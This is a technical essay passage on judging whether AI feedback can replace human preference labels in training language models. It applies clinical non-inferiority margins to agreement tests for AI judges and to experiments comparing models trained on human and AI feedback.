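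Harm therefore needs its own margin and its own test, using prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers. The FDA expects a stricter M2 when failure means an irreversible outcome such as death. Requiring AI feedback to retain only a fraction of the improvement from human feedback seems especially lenient here. In the earlier invented example, the baseline gave harmful answers to 40% of dangerous prompts, and human feedback cut this to 20%. An AI-feedback model that kept half of the improvement would give harmful answers to 30%, which is 50% more than the human-feedback model. Keeping 90% of the improvement would still allow 22%, which is 10% more.

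Whether the margin is a difference or a ratio also matters more when events are rare. In one trial of artificial heart valves in the cardiology review, researchers expected complications in 30.8% of patients who got the standard valve and set a margin of 8.5 percentage points, which allowed a relative increase of 28%. Only 9.6% of those patients had complications, so the same margin allowed an increase of 89%. The error would be much worse for a language model. If a model trained with human feedback gives harmful answers to one dangerous prompt in a thousand, a margin of one percentage point would let that rate rise elevenfold. A ratio, such as "no more than 1.1 times the rate under human feedback", stays strict as the rate falls, but testing it takes a great many prompts.

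Separate margins also have drawbacks. A model can pass any test of harmfulness by refusing to answer, so it must meet the helpfulness margin at the same time, preferably on prompts that include some sensitive but legitimate questions. And if a trial requires the model to meet twenty harm margins, a good model trained on AI feedback will quite likely miss at least one by chance. This is a reason to set margins for only a handful of serious harms, chosen in advance, and to monitor the rest.

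The two margins should probably also differ in kind. For helpfulness, the loss is small and spread over many users, who could reasonably accept it in return for a benefit that reaches them, and a floor of around 47% is at least defensible. For severe harms, the loss falls on a few people, who may get nothing in exchange. The margin there should start from the number of additional injuries that would be tolerable. For some harms, that number may be so close to zero that only evidence of *fewer* harmful answers would be enough.

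## Studies of agreement between AI and human labels

Researchers can test an AI judge before training a model on its labels. They give it items that several people have already labelled and check whether it could have replaced one of those people. Such a study requires no training and often needs only about a hundred items. The main difficulty is deciding how closely the AI's labels must match the human labels.

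### What raw agreement leaves out

UltraFeedback is an early, large dataset of AI feedback, in which GPT-4 rated about 256,000 answers to 64,000 prompts. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) checked GPT-4's judgment by having three students compare 400 pairs of answers and choose the better one or call a tie. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time on average, and with the majority of the three 68.6%.

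GPT-4 agreed with the students 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. Their agreement was 58.1%, 54.7% or 55.4%, depending on the pair, and averaged 56.1%. A rate of 59.7% sounds low for a judge whose labels will train other models, and it would have been a very poor result if the students had agreed with each other 90% of the time.

The higher figure for the majority is also weaker evidence than it seems. A majority vote cancels some of the individual students' noise, so any reasonable judge will match it more often than it matches one person. Cui and colleagues report that the students matched the majority only 60% to 63% of the time, but this is not directly comparable with GPT-4's figure, because they compared GPT-4 with the majority of three students, and each student with the majority of the other two plus GPT-4.

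Errors in human labels can limit how often even a perfect judge agrees with them. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and each annotator independently picks it 75% of the time. Two annotators will agree on 62.5% of pairs. A judge that always picks the better answer will agree with a single annotator only 75% of the time and with a majority of three 84% of the time.

Raw agreement can also flatter a judge. If people rate 95% of conversations as safe, a judge that calls everything safe will agree with them 95% of the time without reading anything. Researchers therefore usually correct for chance. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

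R = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

R equals 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. If two labels are equally common, 50% of label pairs would differ by chance. If 30% differ, R is 1 − 0.30/0.50, or 0.40.

### Holding out one annotator at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a formal test for comparing an AI judge with individual people. At least three annotators label the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers then set one annotator aside and check, for each item, whether the AI judge or that annotator better matches the others.

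Suppose Ana and Ben prefer the first answer, Carla prefers the second, and the AI judge picks the first. With Carla held out, the AI judge matches both remaining annotators and Carla matches neither, so the AI judge does better. With Ana held out, the AI judge and Ana each match Ben but not Carla, so they tie, which counts in favor of both.

For each annotator, the test compares the share of items on which the AI judge did at least as well as the annotator with the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the AI judge. The null hypothesis is that the AI judge's share is lower than the annotator's by ε or more. A t-test on the item-by-item differences determines whether to reject it, with a correction for running one test per annotator. The AI judge passes if the null hypothesis is rejected for at least half of the annotators.

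Each of these wins is a finding of non-inferiority with margin ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 when the annotators are crowdworkers, 0.15 when they are skilled, and 0.2 when they are experts, mostly because experts cost more. The choice of margin can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the AI judge does strictly better than an annotator on 15, strictly worse on 20, and ties on the rest. The judge is then 5 points behind, with a standard error of about 6, so the true deficit could plausibly be as large as 15 points. If the other annotators give similar results, the same set of labels leads to the AI judge failing as a replacement for crowdworkers but passing as a replacement for experts.

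That is backwards for alignment, where developers hire experts because mistakes matter. It also has the same problem as letting a developer's savings widen the margin. Calderon and colleagues say that the consequences of annotation mistakes should influence ε, and that researchers may choose any value they can justify. But they chose their suggested range partly because almost every model failed below 0.05 and almost every model passed above 0.3. That pattern doesn't measure how much worse the labels can get before anyone is harmed.

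Six models, including GPT-4o, were tested on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations with chatbots. It is the closest of the ten to preference labelling. GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but did not win against any of the three experts, even with the generous margin of 0.2. With only about 82 items per expert, this is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse, but the first results from the test did not support replacing people on preference labelling, the task that matters most here.

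Other researchers have since used the test to justify AI judges. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of the internal workings of language models, reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.29 among human annotators and 0.44 between the annotators and the AI judge. The AI judge won all three comparisons. On a second task, its labels matched every annotator's on all 29 items, and the paper calls the judge "statistically indistinguishable" from the annotators. But that result is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of nearly 10%. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that the AI judge outperformed all three graduate-student annotators. If the test's margin is above zero, a pass shows only that the AI judge is not much worse than the human annotators.

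### Hiding the AI judge in a crowd

To claim that an AI judge is indistinguishable from people, researchers need an equivalence test. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) designed one around Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among annotators. They calculate alpha for a group of human annotators, then recalculate it with each person's labels replaced in turn by the AI judge's. If the AI judge labels items like another member of the group, alpha should hardly change.

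They estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping: they draw 40 items at random, with repeats allowed, recalculate every alpha on those items, and do this 300 times. Two one-sided tests then check that alpha has neither fallen nor risen by more than a margin. The margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between the first group of people and a second group who labelled the same items.

GPT-4o mini passed the equivalence test on film ratings but failed it on judging the truthfulness of political statements. On the political statements, alpha barely changed, from 0.098 for the people to 0.100 with GPT-4o mini substituted, but the margin was too uncertain (0.034, with a standard deviation of 0.030 between runs) for the test to confirm equivalence. The failure therefore doesn't show that the model judged differently from people.

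In a control experiment, He and colleagues replaced one annotator's labels on the political statements with random ones, and alpha fell only to 0.090. The random labels failed the test, as GPT-4o mini had, but they came closer to passing, with an average p-value of 0.092 compared with 0.155. Replacing one annotator had little effect because the group had 43. He and colleagues show that this effect shrinks in proportion as the group grows, so the test can miss a very bad judge in a large group unless the margin shrinks too.

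If two human groups happen to be equally consistent, a margin based on the gap between them is close to zero, and even an AI judge that is a perfect substitute for a human will fail the test. An AI judge that identifies the better answer more reliably than people do would also raise alpha, and could fail as a result.

### AltRA-Test and its margin

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct use of non-inferiority so far. All three designers of the alternative annotator test worked on it. That earlier test and the one by He and colleagues both need the same people to label many of the same items. Preference datasets often don't meet this requirement, because hundreds of workers may each label a few pairs, and some datasets don't record who labelled what. AltRA-Test needs only three or more human labels per item, from anyone.

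Each round of the test draws items at random, with repeats allowed. For every item drawn, the researchers pick a panel of k human labels, normally three. They copy the panel and replace one randomly chosen label in the copy with the AI judge's label. They then calculate alpha across all the human panels (R_h) and across all the mixed panels (R_m). Because both sets share the same items and most of the same labels, a draw with many difficult items affects both alphas similarly.

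The null hypothesis is that the AI judge lowers agreement by at least the margin:

R_m + ε ≤ R_h.

The alternative is that R_m + ε > R_h. The margin is

ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h).

Here 1 − R_h is the level of human disagreement, and c is the largest proportional increase in it that researchers will accept, 0.1 by default. The fraction k_c/k adjusts for panel size. Omar and colleagues calibrated c with panels of three, so k_c is 3. One new label has less influence in a panel of ten, so the fraction reduces the margin.

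In the earlier case, 30% of pairs of human labels differ and R_h is 0.40. If 32% of pairs differ in the mixed panels, R_m is 1 − 0.32/0.50, or 0.36, so the AI judge has lowered agreement by 0.04. This loss is within the margin, which is 0.1 × (3/3) × 0.60, or 0.06.

One round is not enough to decide whether the AI judge passes, because R_m − R_h + ε varies from round to round. The judge passes only if the fifth percentile of the values from 300 rounds is above zero. If those values have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the fifth percentile is about −0.03 and the judge fails. It would need about six times as many items to pass. A judge that raised agreement to 0.42 would have a mean of 0.08 and would pass easily with the same standard deviation.

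The default margin of 10% more disagreement applies to the whole panel, two-thirds of which is still human. In a panel of three, two of the three pairs of labels involve the AI judge, so disagreement in those two pairs has to rise by 15% for disagreement across all three to rise by 10%. The margin therefore lets an AI judge disagree with people up to 15% more often than people disagree with each other. Omar and colleagues don't give this figure, but it follows from their formulas if the AI judge uses each label about as often as people do, and it is the same for every panel size.

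Fifteen percent more disagreement lowers agreement much more when people rarely agree than when they nearly always do. The table shows this loss on the chance-corrected scale, under the same assumption. Its third column gives the agreement between the AI judge and people at the edge of the margin, so a real judge would have to do somewhat better to pass.

| Agreement among people (R_h) | Margin (ε) | AI judge's agreement with people at the edge of the margin | Share of human agreement kept |
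|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.885 | 98% |
| 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.54 | 90% |
| 0.28 | 0.072 | 0.17 | 61% |
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 0.13 | 0.087 | 0.00 | 0% |

In the bottom row, an AI judge that labels at random is within the margin. Omar and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with 200 items. A random judge never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed 6% to 12% of the time when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time below that. Collecting more items makes this worse because it narrows the spread of estimates around a loss that is already within the margin. With enough items, a random judge should pass whenever human agreement is below about 0.13.

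Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. That excludes random judges, but at 0.2 the margin still allows an AI judge to lose 60% of the agreement that people have. Calderon and colleagues had advised a smaller margin when annotators agree less. The newer rule instead makes the margin larger, on the reasoning that subjective tasks involve some unavoidable disagreement, which the test should tolerate. That is fair to AI judges, but when human agreement is low, any given loss removes a larger share of it.

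The default of c = 0.1 came from simulations with known correct labels. With this default, 200 items and four possible labels, 98% of judges that were more accurate than the human labelers passed, as did about 1% of those that were less accurate. On two-label tasks, which include the simplest kind of preference label, only 82% of the more accurate judges passed. The simulations give good reason to think that the test can distinguish better judges from worse ones. They don't establish how much loss of agreement is acceptable, so c still isn't an M2 in the regulators' sense.

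There is also one check on real data, using CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known correct labels. People choose the correct label 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But human agreement on those photographs is 0.88, where the margin is very tight. Nobody can run the same check on preferences, because they have no known correct labels.

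### Which AI judges passed

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each dataset. Some models could not handle every medium, so there were 201 pairs of judge and dataset. The AI judge passed in 71 pairs (35%) with the default prompt, which asks the model to reason before it answers, and in 95 pairs (47%) when each judge used whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best for it.

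The second figure is slightly inflated because a judge with five attempts has more chances to pass by luck. A developer who picks a prompt this way should confirm the result on new items. But in most of the 71 default passes, the AI judge was well within the margin. In 59 of them, the mixed panels agreed at least as well as the human panels.

About 100 items were often enough for a judge to pass. Judges that passed with 300 items needed a minimum of 115 on average. This average excludes judges that never passed, so a judge that fails with 100 items may just need a larger sample.

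Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on rating how persuasive an argument is. Agreement among people on persuasiveness was 0.31, and substituting Gemini-3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, lowered it to 0.06. A developer who had checked an AI judge only on restaurant reviews would not have discovered that it failed on persuasiveness.

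MultiPref, which Huang and colleagues used for their training experiments, is one of two datasets especially relevant to alignment. It contains human comparisons of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Agreement among people was 0.28. With the default prompt, Gemini-3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33. Gemini also passed on MultiPref, since with its best prompts it failed only on the four datasets that every judge failed. The two GPT-5.6 models in the study lowered agreement to 0.24, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B lowered it to 0.12.

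The MultiPref result is the best evidence of the three tests that an AI judge can replace a typical annotator of general preferences. It is more encouraging than the failures on MT-Bench a year earlier, but the tests and annotators differ too much to measure progress. On four other preference datasets, covering generated images, web pages, video and speech, human agreement was between 0.01 and 0.12. An AI judge passing on those datasets is very weak evidence, because the human annotators were close to random.

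In the other dataset, DICES-350, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Agreement among them was 0.20, right at the recommended minimum. With the default prompt, only Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open-weight model, raised agreement, to 0.22. The other ten judges lowered it to between 0.06 and 0.16. With their best prompts, four of the eleven judges passed: Gemma-3-12B, Gemini-3.1 Pro and the two GPT-5.6 models.

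Omar and colleagues also ran the older tests on DICES-350, the only one of their datasets that suits all three tests. Nine of the eleven judges passed the alternative annotator test and two passed the equivalence test. The nine included Gemini-3.7 Flash, which had halved the panels' agreement even with its best prompt. A developer who chose the test after seeing the results could therefore report almost any conclusion about AI judges and conversational safety, so the test, like the margin, has to be chosen beforehand.

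Agreement tests, like overall win rates, can hide failures on rare harms. If people disagree with each other on 30% of 300 general comparisons, the default margin allows the AI judge about 13 more disagreements, which could include all of the few comparisons that involve serious harm. So a developer should test the judge separately on each kind of harm that has its own margin, with at least 100 items per kind.

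### Annotators in the minority

An AI judge can pass these tests by following the larger group of annotators and ignoring the rest. For the alternative annotator test, Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge by their measure always gives the majority's answer on tasks with discrete labels.

AltRA-Test behaves similarly. Omar and colleagues simulated annotator pools split between two groups that disagreed on the correct label, in ratios from 9:1 to 5:5. An AI judge that followed the larger group usually passed, sometimes even when it was noisier than the human annotators. A judge that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed when that group was heavily outnumbered.

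The usual defense of comparing AI labels with the majority human label is that training needs one target per item, so only the judgment that annotators share matters. Many developers already discard minority views by taking a majority vote of human labels. Where they do, an AI judge that follows the majority loses nothing that the human labels would have kept.

But in the many preference datasets with one label per pair, the minority does have an influence. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, about 80% of the labels on similar pairs will favor that kind of answer, and the reward model learns a modest gap between the two scores (1.39 points, by the formula in the first section). If an AI judge always sides with the majority, all of those labels will favor that kind of answer, and training will keep widening the gap as if the preference were certain rather than contested. The same judge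 would raise agreement in the mixed panels and pass AltRA-Test comfortably.

Soft labels might help if the AI judge's probabilities matched the actual split among people. Omar and colleagues test only a single label per item and leave comparing whole distributions to future work. They do offer an equivalence version of their test, which fails a judge for making the labels too consistent, but it needs a lot of data. With 300 items, it passed only about half of the simulated judges that were exactly as noisy as people.

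They also suggest running the test separately within each group. The annotators of DICES-350 gave their age, education, gender and race, which define 13 overlapping groups. Of the four judges that passed overall, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups.

These failures should be interpreted cautiously because they were narrow, and with 13 tests a good judge may well fail one by chance. Latinx annotators also had the strictest margin because their agreement was the highest of any group, at 0.25. White annotators had the lowest agreement, at 0.14, which is close to the level at which a random judge can pass. Agreement was below the recommended 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups, so some of the passes may be weaker evidence than the failures. Still, three judges that looked acceptable overall had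 trouble with the same group, the one whose members agreed most about what was unsafe. Developers should know this before using any of these judges to label safety data.

### From labels to trained models

All three tests use human labels as the reference, so they can't detect mistakes that people and the AI judge share. Omar and colleagues simulated such mistakes by giving each item a tempting wrong label. When people and the AI judge both tended to choose it, less accurate judges still passed only 2% of the time, so the shared bias did not help them much. When only people tended to choose it, the pass rate of more accurate judges fell from 100% to 91%, because they disagreed with people's mistakes.

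Errors that human annotators and the AI judge share matter less when the question is only whether AI feedback can replace human feedback. If both prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, human feedback already had that fault, so switching to AI feedback doesn't introduce it. But passing an agreement test is evidence only that the AI labels are about as good as the human labels the developer collected, not that they are good, and the test is easier to pass when the human annotators were careless.

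The larger gap in this evidence is how the labels affect the model that learns from them. Two AI judges could each disagree with the human majority on 15 of 100 pairs, one with no pattern and the other only on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and it preferred the longer one. The two judges could still have the same rate of agreement with people and the same results on all three tests.

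The first judge's mistakes would tend to average out in training, but the second judge's would train the reward model to score longer answers higher. The finished model may then produce answers far longer than any in the 100 pairs, and nobody has compared the AI judge with a person on answers that long.

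## Experiments that train models on both kinds of feedback

To test directly whether AI labels can replace human ones, researchers can train two models that differ only in the source of their labels, then have people compare the answers. Few have done this. Lee and colleagues at Google came closest, in a study first released in 2023 that is still the main evidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2026 review, cites it for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarization. There appears to be no published human-graded comparison of this kind for the leading models of 2025 or 2026.

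### A trial with three arms

Lee and colleagues trained separate models for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation, and giving harmless ones. Each task had a baseline model, a human-feedback model and an AI-feedback model, all built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The summary baseline was trained to imitate summaries by Reddit users, and the baseline for both conversation tasks was a general instruction-following version of PaLM 2.

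The human labels came from public datasets. OpenAI had collected about 92,000 comparisons of summaries, and Anthropic more than 40,000 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and as many for harmlessness. For the AI arm, a much larger version of PaLM 2 relabelled the same pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set of labels and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm in both arms, so the labels were nearly the only difference between them.

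However, the researchers tuned the AI feedback but used the human labels as they found them. They tried up to eleven prompts for the AI judge and kept the one that best matched human labels on a few thousand pairs. They also chose the final version of each trained model partly by how often a language model judged its answers better than the baseline's. This may have slightly disadvantaged human feedback, because people may not prefer the version that an AI judge rates highest.

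For summaries and helpfulness, raters ranked several models' answers to the same prompt, without ties. For harmlessness, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful, since many answers were equally safe. Three people rated the answers to each prompt and agreed reasonably well.

Both kinds of feedback made the models' responses longer. Summaries averaged 164 characters after AI feedback and 161 after human feedback, compared with 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to estimate what the results would have been for responses of equal length.

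| Result, by human raters | As rated | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: human feedback beats baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback beats baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: AI feedback beats human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: human feedback beats baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI feedback beats baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI feedback beats human feedback | 52% | 50% |
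| Harmless answers: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers: human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: AI feedback | 88% | 91% |

The harmlessness result is the easiest to interpret. With AI feedback, 12% of answers were harmful, compared with 24% with human feedback, a statistically significant difference. This shows superiority, so it needs no non-inferiority margin. But the raters did not judge whether the harmless answers were useful. The helpful and harmless models were also separate, so the study doesn't show that one model trained on AI feedback could be both.

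### How much loss the results rule out

Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between models trained on human feedback and models trained on AI feedback, either in summarization or in helpfulness. They didn't test for non-inferiority, but their figures are enough for a rough test.

On summaries, the win rate over the baseline was 23 points above an even split for human feedback and 21 points above for AI feedback, so AI feedback kept 21/23 of the effect, or 91%. After correction for length, it kept 9/11, or 82%. (Using log-odds instead gives 90% and 81%.) On helpfulness, it kept 13/14 of the effect, or 93%, before length correction and all of it after. In the length-corrected head-to-head comparison of summaries, AI feedback had a 47% win rate against human feedback, which implies that it kept only about 73% of the effect.

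How far to trust these figures depends on the number of comparisons behind each result, but the paper gives only a total of about 2,000 rated prompts. For another pair of summarization models, it reports win rates of 68% and 71%, with a p-value of 0.07 for the difference. About 1,500 ratings per comparison would produce that p-value, which could mean 500 prompts with three raters each. This estimate is rough, because rounding in the published percentages alone would allow anything from about 900 to 3,500 ratings. Three people's ratings of the same two summaries are also not independent, so 1,500 ratings may carry little more information than 500 independent ones.

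The next table shows the summary results under three assumptions about the number of independent comparisons. The last two columns give the smallest share of human feedback's effect that AI feedback could have kept, given a 95% interval. To find it, write f for the share and look for the largest f at which

(AI feedback's lead over baseline) − f × (human feedback's lead over baseline)

is still reliably above zero. This is the synthesis method applied within a single trial. It treats the two leads as independent, which is slightly pessimistic, since both models faced the same baseline answers.

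| Independent comparisons | AI feedback's win rate against human feedback, as rated (50%) | Length-corrected (47%) | Share of effect kept, at least | Share kept, length-corrected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 43.1–56.9% | 40.1–53.9% | 60% | 19% |
| 500 | 45.6–54.4% | 42.6–51.4% | 70% | 40% |
| 1,500 | 47.5–52.5% | 44.5–49.5% | 79% | 56% |

With a five-point margin, AI feedback passes if the whole interval lies above 45%. Before correction for summary length, it passes with 500 comparisons or more. After correction, it fails in every row, and with 1,500 comparisons the whole interval lies below 50%, which would make AI feedback significantly worse than human feedback. If the margin is half of the effect, AI feedback passes in every row before correction, but only in the bottom row after it. No row shows that AI feedback kept 90% of the effect.

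The length-corrected columns are less reliable than they look, because their intervals ignore the uncertainty in the regression itself. When Lee and colleagues compared human feedback with the baseline again in a later experiment, the raw win rate barely changed, from 73% to 74%, but the length-corrected rate rose from 61% to 67%. Since the corrected rate can shift by six points between experiments, it can't show whether AI feedback was three points behind human feedback.

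The helpfulness result looks better. The 52% win rate as rated would narrowly meet a five-point margin even with 200 comparisons, and the corrected 50% would meet it with 500. So the study gives fairly good evidence that AI feedback kept most of the benefit of human feedback on two tasks with small models, but it doesn't show that AI feedback kept all of it.

### One model per arm

The margins in that analysis were set after the results were known. Someone could therefore make AI feedback pass by choosing the raw figures and a five-point margin, or make it fail by choosing the corrected figures. This is not the fault of Lee and colleagues, but it limits what their results can establish.

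The lack of repeated training runs is a bigger problem. The study reports one model per arm, so its intervals can only reflect chance in the choice of prompts and raters, not randomness in training. Training each model again on the same labels would have produced somewhat different models, and perhaps a different winner.

The paper's results suggest how much win rates can vary between experiments. The standard AI-feedback method for summaries beat the baseline 71% of the time in the main experiment but 67% in a later one, possibly because of a new training run, different prompts or different raters. This four-point difference is twice the gap between human and AI feedback in the main result. Collecting more ratings of the same two models would narrow the interval but would not account for this variation.

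Lee and colleagues also claim a narrower scope for their findings than many who cite them. They write that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard for preference labels in fields such as medicine and law.

### Less accurate reward models, equally good answers

The study measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred, using human labels kept out of training. The reward models trained on AI labels did worse than those trained on human labels on every task: 74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness, and 69.7% against 72.1% for harmlessness. Yet the language models trained with the AI-label reward models did about as well as those trained with the human-label ones on the first two tasks, and better on the third.

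Part of the explanation is probably that the test favored human labels. As Lee and colleagues point out, the held-out labels came from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model can gain accuracy by learning those annotators' habits, which won't help much when different people rate the finished model. The test also used pairs of existing answers. During reinforcement learning the model writes new answers, often unlike the old ones, and the reward model's errors on these new answers are the ones that harm the finished model.

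A small experiment on label quality makes reward-model accuracy look even less reliable. Lee and colleagues trained two AI-feedback models for summaries, changing only the judge's prompt. Labels from a basic prompt matched people's 76.1% of the time, and labels from a detailed prompt that also asked for reasoning matched 78.0% of the time. People preferred the summaries from the detailed-prompt model 59% of the time, or 55% after length correction, but its reward model was less accurate, at 74.2% compared with 77.9% for the basic prompt.

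So the better model was the one predicted by agreement between labels, not by reward-model accuracy. With two models and one comparison, that could easily be luck, and the researchers say firm conclusions would need much more rigorous experiments. Still, rewording the judge's prompt made a bigger difference to people's preferences than replacing human labels with AI ones. "AI feedback" isn't a single treatment, so a trial of one judge with one prompt is weak evidence about other judges or prompts.

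Some disagreements with human labels may be improvements. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compared automatic scores for answers with human choices on about 5,200 pairs and found that they agreed 68% of the time. On the pairs where they disagreed, models trained on the scores did better than models trained on the human labels. This could be because many of the human labels on those pairs were wrong.

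### A judge that agreed with people but trained a worse model

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a cheap simulator of human feedback so that researchers could test training methods without paying annotators. To check the simulator, they also trained models on real human labels, which makes the study useful for comparing the two kinds of feedback.

AlpacaFarm fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open-weight model, on 10,000 example answers to make the baseline. It then collected labels on 10,000 pairs of the baseline's answers, from a pool of 16 crowdworkers and from GPT-4, and trained a model on each set of labels with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Crowdworkers compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The human-feedback model won 55% of its comparisons with Davinci003, the GPT-4-feedback model 50%, and the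 baseline 44%.

AI feedback therefore kept 6 of the 11 points that human feedback gained, or 55%. The five-point gap between the two is barely statistically significant, and the study is too small to estimate the share precisely. By the method used for the table above, AI feedback could have kept anything from about a tenth of the gain to nearly all of it, so the study clearly fails to show non-inferiority.

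An agreement study would not have predicted this result. GPT-4 agreed with human labelers 65% of the time, and they agreed with each other 66% of the time, so GPT-4 seemed nearly interchangeable with a crowdworker.

The two studies may differ because the same pool of crowdworkers supplied the training labels and graded the results in *AlpacaFarm*. The model trained on human feedback could therefore learn its graders' preferences, including one for longer answers, which Dubois and colleagues also document. The raters in the Google study presumably did not supply its training labels, which OpenAI and Anthropic had collected earlier. If this explains the difference, AI feedback did worse in *AlpacaFarm* partly because it did not fit the model to the preferences of 16 particular people, and a developer with millions of users may not want that fit.

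Dubois and colleagues also trained a model on deliberately noisy AI labels. They used 13 simulated annotators with different prompts and underlying models, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The model won 43% of the time, no better than the baseline. Random errors average out only if there are enough labels, and 10,000 were evidently too few for this much noise. An AI judge's consistency can be an advantage when the dataset is small.

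### When human feedback is a weak control

A more recent comparison shows how much conclusions about AI feedback depend on the quality of the human labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train a small Qwen2.5 model on labels from GPT-4o and on human labels, again with Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's summaries.

On the conversations, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels beat the baseline 49.2% of the time, and the model trained on the original human labels beat it 51.0% of the time. With about 4,000 test prompts, each figure is uncertain by around 1.5 points, so neither kind of label had a demonstrable effect. The two models' similar results therefore don't show that AI labels preserve the benefit of human labels, because the human labels had no demonstrable benefit here.

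Xu and colleagues suspected that many of the human labels were wrong. They trained a reward model on all the labels, then flipped the 25% it disagreed with. The model they trained on the cleaned labels beat the baseline 55.7% of the time. The AI labels had looked about as good as the original human labels, but they looked clearly worse than the cleaned ones, even though the researchers had collected no new human judgments.

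On the summaries, cleaning the human labels made little difference. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels beat the baseline 59.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the original human labels and 60.2% for the cleaned ones. Measured by how far each win rate exceeds 50%, AI feedback kept 98% of the gain from the original labels and 90% of the gain from the cleaned ones. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged all of these results, so they don't establish that people would notice the same differences.

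In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured how well models balanced refusing unsafe requests with answering safe ones. On the main measure, a combined score out of 100, the model trained with human feedback scored 91.7. This was lower than both the model trained with their AI-graded method (97.1) and a model trained only to be helpful, with no safety training (95.8).

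Their method replaces the annotators and also changes how the reward is calculated. The researchers divided a detailed safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. During reinforcement learning, the system adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model.

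In the human arm, by contrast, annotators had vague instructions. When ranking answers about self-harm, some favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. People might have done much better with the precise rules the AI grader used. The AI arm also relied on human judgment, since its ordinary reward model learned from human labels for helpfulness, and the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's prompts.

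The gain over human feedback came mainly from fewer needless refusals. Mu and colleagues describe the two methods' safety as comparable, so the combined score is not evidence that AI feedback prevented more harm. The study does show that a developer with clear rules and a good grader can improve on a poorly instructed group of annotators. The choice of grader also matters a great deal, as accuracy on the individual statements ranged from 44% for the smallest model they tried to 94% for the largest.

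### When the baseline is weak

The baseline can distort a comparison as badly as the control can. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) has no human-feedback arm, but it shows how a weak baseline can make AI feedback look powerful.

Many open models of the time learned from example answers by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels by GPT-4, a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with several base models. AI feedback improved most of them substantially, often raising their win rate against an older GPT-3 model by more than 10 points. But the same base models did as well or better when trained only on example answers by GPT-4. Adding AI feedback after that training improved them little or not at all.

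This happened even though the test favored AI feedback, because the model that supplied the labels also graded the results, using the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a weak model may never produce an answer worth reinforcing. A judge can only choose between the two answers it is shown, and if both are poor, the weak model may learn more by imitating a better answer.

If the baseline in a non-inferiority trial has easily avoided faults, human and AI labels might both correct them and look equally good, and the trial would miss a difference that would matter in a well-made model. The baseline should therefore be the best supervised model that the developer could reasonably build. The Google study doesn't clearly meet this standard for summaries, where the baseline had learned from whatever summaries Reddit users wrote.

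But transfer from a stronger model can't be the whole explanation for AI feedback's success. Lee and colleagues also had the baseline model for helpfulness score its own answers from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting model to the baseline 66% of the time, even though no stronger model was used. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn against applying their result to human feedback. People find it much easier to recognize a good answer than to write one, so human preference labels may add something that human-written examples lack.

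### Mixing human and AI labels

According to the 2026 review, many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality. A mixture of human and AI labels can match human feedback even when AI labels alone would fall short, so a successful trial of a mixture supports using that mixture but not removing its remaining human labels.

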